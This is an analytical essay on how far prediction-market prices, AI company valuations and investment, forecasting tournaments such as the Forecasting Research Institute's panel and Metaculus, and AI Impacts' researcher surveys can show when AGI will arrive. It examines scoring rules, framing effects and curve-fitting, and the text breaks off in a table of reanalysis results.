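Even without any delay, a price need not equal the traders' average belief. Charles Manski showed this in 2006 for traders who don't mind risk. Suppose that they all have the same budget and stake all of it. Traders who put the probability of the event above the price p buy Yes and get 1/p contracts per dollar, and the rest buy No and get 1/(1 − p). Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the market balances when the share of traders buying Yes is p. A price of 20 cents then means that 20% of traders put the probability above 20%. The average belief could be as low as about 4%, if those traders are just above 20% and everyone else thinks the event impossible, or as high as about 36%, if those traders are certain of it and everyone else is just below 20%.

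Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that prices are more informative if traders are cautious. With logarithmic utility, a trader with wealth w who believes the probability is q holds w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) Yes contracts at price p, where a negative number means No contracts. These positions cancel out when p is the average belief weighted by wealth. Logarithmic utility is probably closer to how serious traders behave, but the price is still an average over the people who chose to trade, and one rich enthusiast counts for as much as many poorer sceptics.

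AGI can also distort contract prices, as it does bond prices, by changing what a dollar is worth. In a hypothetical case, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving before a contract ends, and in a third of those futures it kills everyone. Traders can ignore the futures in which they are dead, so even with no delay the contract would trade at 20/90, or 22 cents, rather than 30. The price could also be too high. If traders expect AGI to take their jobs, a dollar might be worth twice as much to them in the futures where it arrives, and a contract with a 30% chance of paying out would then trade at 46 cents.

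### AGI contracts in 2026

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives Kalshi's rules and prices. For Polymarket's contracts, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives a price, and the site Struct records trading. On Manifold, where people bet with play money called mana, a small market asks *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*

| Market | What has to happen | Date of reading | Price | Total traded |
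|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 3 Apr 2026 | Before 2027: 15%; before 2028: 26%; before 2030: 44% | Not listed |
| Polymarket | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI by 31 Dec 2026 | 3 Jun 2026 | 12% | $78,000 |
| Polymarket | Same, by 31 Dec 2025 | Last trades | 0.1% | $358,000 |
| Manifold | Someone publicly demonstrates an AI with a list of abilities before 2030 | May 2026 | 50% | 291 mana |

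Only the Manifold market is about a capability. Its conditions include expert-level work in at least five fields, learning new tasks from few or no examples, and carrying out plans without help. The Kalshi and Polymarket contracts are about what OpenAI announces. Another company could build AGI first, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to announce it early or late. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the deadline, and OpenAI would announce it in 60% of those cases and claim it prematurely in 10% of the others, the chance of an announcement is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. Many other combinations give the same 25%, so estimating the chance of AGI from the price also requires estimates of how OpenAI would behave.

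The correction for delay is small for the 2026 contract. With No at 88 cents, 211 days to go and a required return of 4%, the chance of an announcement is about 10% instead of 12%. The correction matters more for Kalshi's 44%. If Kalshi paid no interest, correcting the No price would give a 35% chance, while correcting the Yes price would give 51%.

Few people trade these contracts. By 11 June, 504 people had traded Polymarket's 2026 contract, and only $9,139 was available to trade against, so a few thousand dollars could probably have moved the price. By contrast, Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million.

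Thin trading makes prices unreliable even for simple questions about AI. According to Fortune (2026), the research firm Allium found that Kalshi's contracts on the rental price of AI chips were typically about 10% off the final price two days before closing. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists out-of-date quotes and wide gaps between buying and selling prices among the problems with Kalshi's contracts on economic statistics. That study deals with these problems by looking for patterns across many data releases, which isn't possible for an event that happens at most once.

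Traders also have to predict how a market's rules will be interpreted. On Polymarket, a proposed outcome becomes final after two hours if nobody challenges it, and a challenge can lead to a vote. ClearMarket notes that the rules for the AGI contract allow several sources of evidence but set no order of priority if they conflict. For instance, if OpenAI's chief executive told an interviewer that the company had "basically" built AGI, newspapers might report this as an announcement and the company might then deny making one.

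The creator of a series of Manifold markets that included *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, leaving moderators to work out the criteria. One suggestion was to copy another market, which depends on an AI passing a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. A comment on the same page cites a study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. A trader could therefore have correctly predicted how capable AI would become and still have lost.

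Real money gives people a stronger reason to correct a bad price, and it may attract insiders. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but should make prices more accurate. Insiders probably improve long-range forecasts less, because an OpenAI employee may well know about an announcement planned for next month but is unlikely to know what the company will announce in 2029.

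### Why AI share prices don't give a date

Investors have far more money in the shares of AI companies than in AGI contracts. A share's price depends on the profits that investors expect, how much they discount future profits, and how the shares do when investors most need money. Chow and colleagues consider it "simply futile" to extract AI timelines from prices that combine all these factors.

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, shows how much depends on assumptions such as the margin, which is the share of revenue left as cash once the business has matured. He calculated how much yearly revenue OpenAI would need in ten years to justify the $852 billion valuation from its March 2026 funding round, and did the same for Anthropic's $965 billion valuation from its May round.

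| Discount rate | Margin | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1,321bn | $1,469bn |
| 15% | 40% | $797bn | $879bn |
| 10% | 25% | $571bn | $638bn |
| 10% | 40% | $347bn | $386bn |

The required revenue varies almost fourfold at the same valuation. Under the first set of assumptions, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash earned after the tenth year. The valuations also depend on expected market share, since a company's shares could collapse if a competitor built AGI first. If competition keeps prices low, AI could transform the economy while its developers earn little.

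Investors may even pay more for AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by half but cuts that of ordinary households by a quarter. In the model, AI shares do well when those households need money, so they buy the shares as insurance. If such an advance has a 1% chance of happening each year, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is roughly twice that of other shares. This figure deserves some caution because Chen states that AI wrote nearly all of the paper and identifies an error in one of its other results. But the mechanism is plausible, so high prices for AI shares could reflect a small chance of a harmful advance in AI rather than a high chance of AGI soon.

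### What AI investment implies about growth

Companies' spending may be more informative than their share prices, because managers presumably expect to earn the money back. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made capital investments of $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) asked how much more productive the AI sector must become for this spending to break even. They estimated the companies' capital before the boom at $620 billion and their total investment from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. At 25% depreciation a year, the sector's productivity must rise by a factor of (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75, or about 2.7. Because the sector is small, this rise would add only about 5% to GDP by 2030.

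Their larger estimates depend on further jumps as well as investment. They assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. One extra jump brings the total gain in GDP to 20%, and two bring it to 58%. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and they support it by citing Metaculus forecasts and the survey of AI researchers. Averaging these scenarios with forecasts and surveys would therefore partly count the same opinions twice.

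They infer growth after 2030 from share prices. In May 2026 the dividend yield of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was 1.06%. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. But the 8% includes an assumed premium of 5 percentage points for the risk of holding shares. With a premium of 3 points, the same share prices would imply growth of about 4.6%.

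The companies could also be wrong, or spending for other reasons. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom may be a bubble, and that companies in a winner-takes-all race can together invest too much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that the biggest investors often make the boldest claims about AI timelines, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the claims. Optimism can also help create the growth that investors expect. In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), temporary enthusiasm raises share prices and pays for new capital. If the enthusiasm lasts long enough, the economy stays on a path of higher investment and wages even after share prices fall.

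Wachter and Wachter's model suggests that heavy investment in AI is compatible with bond yields, which show no sign that investors expect explosive growth. With moderate risk aversion, their most optimistic scenario raises the risk-free interest rate only from 3.6% to 4.2%, because people who are unsure whether the gains will arrive save more as a precaution. Their long-run growth rate of about 7% is also far below the 30% assumed for transformative AI.

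## What forecasters' predictions measure

Forecasters state their probabilities directly, so readers don't have to infer them from a price or a yield. But a stated probability is only useful if the forecaster believes it and has thought about it carefully. Forecasting tournaments encourage honesty and care by scoring forecasts against outcomes. Scoring works well for next month's oil price but much less well for long-range questions such as AGI, so the organisers of long-range forecasts have had to find substitutes.

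### How a score rewards honesty

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose someone believes an event has a 30% chance. If they report 30%, they expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If they report 10%, they expect 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25. In general, a report that differs from their belief by d raises their expected score by d², so they do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

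Some scoring rules that look just as sensible are not proper, because forecasters can expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. If the score were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome rather than its square, with lower scores being better, someone who believes an event has a 30% chance would expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 from reporting 30%, but only 0.30 from reporting 0%.

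Forecasters often give an AI timeline as a few dates, such as the year by which they see a 25% chance of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel scores such answers with a rule that, for the 25% year, penalises each year the forecast is too late three times as heavily as each year it is too early. Forecasters therefore do best by giving the year by which they actually see a 25% chance of AGI.

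Prizes can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. In a hypothetical contest, a hundred people answer one question, all of them believe the chance is 30%, and the best score wins $1,000. If everyone is honest, they split the prize and get $10 each. If one person reports 0% instead, that person has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Metaculus's tournaments had this problem because they paid only the top few places. The tournaments also gave forecasters a reason to withhold useful information. Good Judgment Open, one of the two routes to becoming a superforecaster, used a scoring rule that was not proper.

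Identifying skilled forecasters also takes many questions, because anyone can be lucky once or twice. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, puts the number at about 100 different questions, which took that project nine months. The project's superforecasters were probably not just lucky, since they stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions.

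### When the score comes too late

AGI arrives at most once, so even a perfectly scored AGI question would provide only one of the hundred outcomes needed to recognise a good forecaster. The question may also take decades to resolve. At an interest rate of 4%, a $1,000 prize payable in 2050 is worth about $390 in 2026, and a forecaster may doubt that the organiser will still exist to pay it. The delay leaves little reward for spending a week on the question instead of ten minutes, though it doesn't give anyone a reason to lie.

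Forecasters have a reason to misreport if their score won't matter in some possible futures. Like traders in event contracts, they can ignore any future in which AGI kills everyone, so the probability of AGI that earns them the best score is lower than the one they believe. When the question is whether AI will cause human extinction, the best-scoring answer is always zero. Few people are likely to misreport for a small prize, but scoring can't correct forecasters who underestimate the danger.

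Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary tournaments are a bad fit for such questions. They propose adding "intersubjective" measures, which score people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. They acknowledge that the gain in information may be modest and extend only one to five years ahead.

### Predicting other forecasters

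The best-tested of these measures is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues designed for questions that nobody can resolve in time (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). The organiser recruits people with good track records, divides them into separate groups, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to another group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to aim for the truth, their best guess at the truth is also their best guess at that group's median.

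The method's weakness is that forecasters can win with any answer they share. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, only 500 million is a safe answer. The method therefore depends on the forecasters' reputations. It also requires that they don't conspire with friends in the other group, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping the groups anonymous.

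In a June 2021 test of the method, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Each was randomly assigned to be scored with a Brier score, scored on closeness to superforecasters' answers, or not scored. The five best in each scored group won $100. The errors below are for the median person in each group, measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, so lower is better.

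| Basis of the score | People | Error of central estimate | Error of whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The actual outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The actual outcome (superforecasters only) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the outcome (p = 0.40). It did slightly worse for whole distributions (p = 0.03), which is a drawback for AI timelines, where the early and late tails matter. People in the two scored groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey. These results are fairly good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people to try. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, because the questions were less than four weeks from resolution and people could base their answers on recent data. Nobody has tested the method on a question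 where informed opinion was badly wrong for decades.

Reciprocal scoring can also push forecasts towards the expected consensus. Suppose every forecaster has seen a published median of 2050 for AGI and has private evidence they consider equally reliable. Anna's private evidence points to 2030, so she averages the two and estimates 2040. She expects the others' private evidence to centre on 2040 too, and their answers to centre on 2045 after they average it with the published median. If she is paid only for matching them, she should say 2045. If the others reason in the same way, she should move later still, and in the end everyone says 2050, whatever their private evidence.

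Karger and colleagues' mathematical model avoids this result by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting point. They do discuss the case where someone knows something the other group doesn't, and recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams help when the fact is in an untranslated article, which is their example, but wouldn't help with confidential results from inside an AI company or with a judgment that is hard to pass on.

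### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used these ideas in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom specialised in a particular danger such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Over four stages, participants explained their forecasts and discussed each other's. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes rewards for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute used reciprocal scoring for questions that would take too long to resolve.

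According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that they would agree on good predictions, but in most categories of risk they did not agree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views and that the experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

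The participants had far more time and incentive to persuade each other than people usually do, so their failure to do so suggests that the disagreement was not mainly about facts that only one side had. It may have come from different starting assumptions, such as how often to believe warnings about new technology. The median forecast from such a group is therefore a midpoint between two camps rather than a conclusion both reached after hearing the arguments.

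The participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave the lowest probabilities of disaster from AI. If that skill reflects skill at forecasting, this is evidence for the lower numbers. But nearly half the participants were superforecasters, who were mostly sceptical, and people may find it easier to predict a group whose views they share.

The tournament also showed how strongly the wording of an event affects a timeline. The superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as profoundly. They gave a 3.75% chance of a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070, and a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Asking what a named person will say makes a vague event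 easier to resolve, but the forecast then depends partly on that person's standards.

### The expert panel and its three scenarios

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it plans to survey every month for at least three years. Unlike a single tournament, the panel can show whether the same people are changing their minds. By the time of the white paper, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

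Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and written rules for resolving them. Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations. It resolves questions from published data where it can, and otherwise plans to ask the panel to estimate the true value on the resolution date. Some questions depend directly on what panellists will later think, and one of these led to a dispute.

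The question described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. The white paper originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the institute had instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030.

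The probability a panellist gives an outcome can be far from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. In an example adapted from titotal's, a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would choose it even if it didn't. They should therefore expect a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. A panellist with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute uses squared error, for which the best answer is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities. Under absolute error, the first panellist's best answer would be 20%, the share they expect in the more likely case.

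Few panellists are likely to have done this arithmetic during the survey, and the scenario text ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was. The answers therefore probably mix probabilities with predicted shares, and nobody can now separate the two.

The institute corrected the wording of the white paper, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of its authors, defended the design. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question could not be scored, whereas a vote can be. Asking about the group also gives a panellist who will answer "rapid" whatever happens a reason to report what others will think. He added that the error had little effect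 on the white paper's five main findings. titotal accepts most of this but would also ask the direct question, which seems right, because an answer that can be scored but has no clear meaning does little to show readers what experts believe.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, which might lead people to expect more. It includes household robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while Metaculus users at the time expected a reliable household robot in mid-2032. The institute replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower.

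The panel's 2026 AGI question again depends on later agreement, in this case whether more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This wording avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, because a majority either agrees or doesn't. But the institute has promised only three years of surveys, so a forecast of 2050 predicts the opinions of a panel that may no longer exist by then. Its members could also agree too early out of enthusiasm, or too late because their standard for AGI keeps rising as AI improves.

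### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus's combined forecast, called the community prediction, uses only each user's latest forecast and gives more weight to recent ones. For a question about a date, users submit a probability distribution, and the headline date is the median of the weighted average of these distributions. In the formula that Metaculus has traditionally used, the nth-oldest forecast has a weight proportional to e^√n. If this still applies, then on a question with 1,900 forecasters the newest 60 or so forecasts have half the total weight. The headline date can therefore respond quickly to news, but it can also move because different people have submitted forecasts.

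Metaculus has two main AGI questions, each with criteria that a single AI system has to meet. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* sets out the criteria for both.

| Skill | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
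| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences | Average 90% on a broad set of academic questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Technical skill | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college-entrance exam | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Interaction | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

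The community's median dates have not consistently moved earlier as AI has improved. The oldest median below comes from the same page, which is undated. The later ones come from the 80,000 Hours review and Metaculus's list of questions.

| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, before April 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 26 January 2031 |
| February 2026 | Not given | 2033 |
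| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The Metaculus median for weakly general AI had moved more than two years later by July 2026. One reason is that forecasters have to replace any date that passes without the event. Another is probably the criteria, which require someone to run an unusual Turing test and an old video game on the same system, under limits on its training data, and publish the results. An AI could have the required abilities for years before anyone did this. The later median is therefore weak evidence that Metaculus users had become more sceptical about AI.

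The Metaculus forecasts appear inconsistent about the time between weak AGI and the general system. In the undated reading, the medians for the two were about 57 months apart. But on a separate Metaculus question about the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, the median answer was only about 26 months. According to the post, that question defines superintelligent AI the same way as the general system.

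Both answers can be right, because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians. An invented example with three equally likely futures illustrates this.

| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2026 | 2028 | 2 years |
| Second | 2026 | 2031 | 5 years |
| Third | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years |
| Median | 2026 | 2031 | 2 years |

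The median dates are five years apart, although the median gap is two years. So a single forecaster with consistent beliefs could have produced numbers very close to the ones on Metaculus.

The forecasts may still have been somewhat inconsistent. The questions had different forecasters, some of whom had probably forgotten to update their answers, and the third question may have used another definition of weak AGI. One commenter suggested that too few people were motivated to exploit the mismatch. A market trader could profit by betting against both prices until they were consistent. A Metaculus user can improve their own score by being consistent but gains nothing directly from correcting everyone else.

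### Effort, self-selection and old forecasts

Critics of these crowds have some good evidence in how little time panellists spent on each question. The median expert on the panel spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, or about eight minutes per question, including writing an explanation. Superforecasters spent about twice as long. The timer stopped when people left the survey page, even for research, so the real figures are somewhat higher. Many panellists had been thinking about AI for years, but eight minutes isn't long enough to build a new model of when AGI will arrive, so the answers are mostly opinions that people already held.

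Most people the institute might have surveyed also chose not to take part. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute drew its four groups of experts from lists of 4,013 people, of whom 280 completed a survey. Others joined on the recommendation of people already invited. In the first survey, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of the experts, compared with 18% of those invited. Some panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information, which is honest but removes some of the best-informed answers.

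The institute reweighted the responses to match the people it had invited, and its results hardly changed. This is a good answer to worries about effective altruists or lab employees in particular. But it can't rule out that, within each group, people who replied expected different things from AI than those who didn't.

The main complaint about the 2022 superforecasters is that their answers predate ChatGPT. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* considers their estimates "pretty weak evidence", partly because their forecasts of the computing power available for AI were very wrong. This error is perhaps the most damaging point, because many models of AI timelines use computing power as an input.

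Newer forecasts address part of this complaint. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale whose maximum, 10, means something like the rise of humans. Among the 264 people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. By then the superforecasters' median date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts', so a lack of technical knowledge no longer seems to explain why superforecasters expect AGI to be decades away. The two groups were also about equally accurate overall on the questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025.

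The institute hopes eventually to learn whether people who are accurate about the next few years have different views of the distant future. It had accuracy scores from other studies for some members of the public, and compared them with the same people's forecasts about AI. The correlations were weak, ranging from −0.2 to 0.27. More accurate people tended to expect less progress in drug discovery and self-driving cars but more investment in AI, so giving extra weight to the best forecasters would not have shifted the group's predictions consistently toward faster or slower progress.

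## What surveys of AI researchers measure

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys, including many people who have hardly thought about when machines will match human workers. The surveys therefore measure what a broad group of AI researchers guess when asked. By contrast, most people who forecast AGI on Metaculus or join a forecasting panel do so because the subject interests them.

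### Four surveys in eight years

AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions in each of its surveys. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the first two surveys went to recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. The response rates for the first three surveys come from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The first two dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) come from its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and the figures for the fourth survey come from Portfolio.

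| Survey | Authors invited from | Response rate | Respondents | HLMI: 50% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | Somewhat above 15% | 352 | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | About 17% | 738 | 2059 |
| October 2023 | Six venues | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Same six venues | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 |

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' own report on the fourth survey, came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed 23% of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. This may be harmless, but the AI Impacts FAQ lists the exclusion of 20% of completed questionnaires among the weaknesses of another group's survey.

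Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved two years earlier. It then moved 12 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Part of the jump in 2023 could come from the four new venues. However, AI Impacts found that the wider group gave similar answers about the risk of extinction, which is weak evidence that the new venues didn't much affect the dates either. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the date for automating all occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023. It moved again to 2098 in 2024. Since both dates moved earlier, researchers probably did change their minds.

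The 2042 figure is best treated as an opinion from the end of 2024, because opinion doesn't always move in one direction. If the date had kept moving at the pace of the last two surveys, five years earlier every 14 months, researchers would have been saying 2034 or 2035 by the time the results came out. But 80,000 Hours notes that the Metaculus median for AGI became two years later over the year to February 2026.

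### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asks some respondents, chosen at random, about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and asks the others about the automation of every occupation. It tells both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The forecast date for occupations was 105 years later than the date for tasks in the 2022 survey, 69 years later in the 2023 survey, and 56 years later in the 2024 survey.

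If an occupation is made up of tasks, these answers can't both be right. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so for any year y

P(every occupation automatable by y) ≥ P(every task automatable by y)

The 50% date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. In 2023 the combined answer gave tasks a 50% chance by 2047, so a consistent group would give occupations at least a 50% chance by then. Instead, the combined answer for occupations only reached 20% in 2051. Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to contradict themselves. But large groups chosen at random from the same researchers should have roughly the same beliefs.

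The answers could be consistent if the questions describe substantially different events. Someone might read "task" as something small, like writing an email or a function, and think that doing a whole job also requires planning, judgment and responsibility. HLMI would then be a much easier milestone. But this reading still implies that, for most of a lifetime, machines would do every such task better than people without being able to do every job. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the researchers really expect people to "effectively sit on that for several generations".

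The gap also appears for a single occupation. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2043. The median for HLMI by the same year, among respondents who were also asked for a probability, was 30%. HLMI would include every task in AI research, so the first number should be at least as large as the second. This makes it harder to attribute the gap to a few occupations that respondents don't expect to be automated until the 22nd century.

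The HLMI question, unlike the one about occupations, also tells people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, such as a catastrophic war. That could in principle explain a later date for occupations. But to lower the chance of HLMI by 2047 from 50% to 20%, researchers would have to see a 60% chance of a disruption that prevents automation, since 50% × (1 − 60%) = 20%. It seems unlikely that they are that pessimistic.

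The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Respondents asked about all occupations must first give dates for particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon. Picturing a robot operating on a patient probably brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may also have imagined people keeping a few jobs, like the priesthood, even though the instructions rule this out. It also considers whether they were just not thinking carefully.

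Some readers may miss the inconsistency because secondary sources change the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes HLMI as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. If researchers had been asked about that definition, a 69-year wait for AI to do the remaining professions would be fairly plausible.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

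AI Impacts also varies the kind of answer it asks for. Half the respondents give the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within a stated number of years (the fixed-years framing). Each person gets the same framing throughout. The medians below are calculated from the raw 2023 answers and come from Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts.

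| Event | Median wait, from people asked for a year | Median chance, from people asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50%, 50 years for 90% | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 40 years for 10%, 70 years for 50%, 100 years for 90% | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 2043, 20 years away. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI by a given date, the median was 30% for 2043 and reached 50% only for 2063, 40 years away. Both groups were given the same definition of HLMI, so the 20-year difference comes entirely from how the question was asked.

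The same thing happens with more concrete questions. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or an earlier year. Adamczewski notes that asking for a probability has systematically produced later predictions in these surveys than asking for a year. One guess is that people are reluctant to give a high probability for any date someone else has chosen. Another is that they are reluctant to name a year they won't live to see.

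The two framing effects add up. Researchers asked for a year about tasks appear to expect humans to lose their advantage at work within 20 years, while those asked for a probability about occupations appear to see only a 10% chance of this within 50 years. A journalist could report either result as the view of the field without misquoting anyone.

### From three points to one curve

Every respondent provides three points, whichever framing they get. AI Impacts turns each person's points into a full curve and then averages the curves.

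Take a respondent in 2023 who gives the median answers for HLMI: a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a family of curves that starts at zero and can have a long tail of late dates. Two numbers, the shape and the scale, determine the curve. If F(t) is the fitted probability that HLMI arrives within t years, the computer looks for the shape and scale that minimise

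(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)²

For this respondent, who never sees the curve, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years work well, giving probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88%.

The fit isn't always good, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That multiplies the odds by 777 but adds little to the squared error, which is the same for a miss of five percentage points near 99% as for one near 50%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

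AI Impacts then averages all respondents' fitted probabilities for each calendar year to produce a combined curve. The published date of 2047 is the year in which that curve crosses 50%. It isn't the date that the median respondent gave, and respondents who were asked only for probabilities never gave a 50% date.

Averaging people's years instead would be misleading, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Among those asked when all occupations would have a 50% chance of being automatable, the mean answer was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

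### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski changed this procedure in four ways. He merged the task and occupation answers, took the median instead of the mean of the respondents' probabilities in each year, fitted more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and showed how widely the respondents disagree.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
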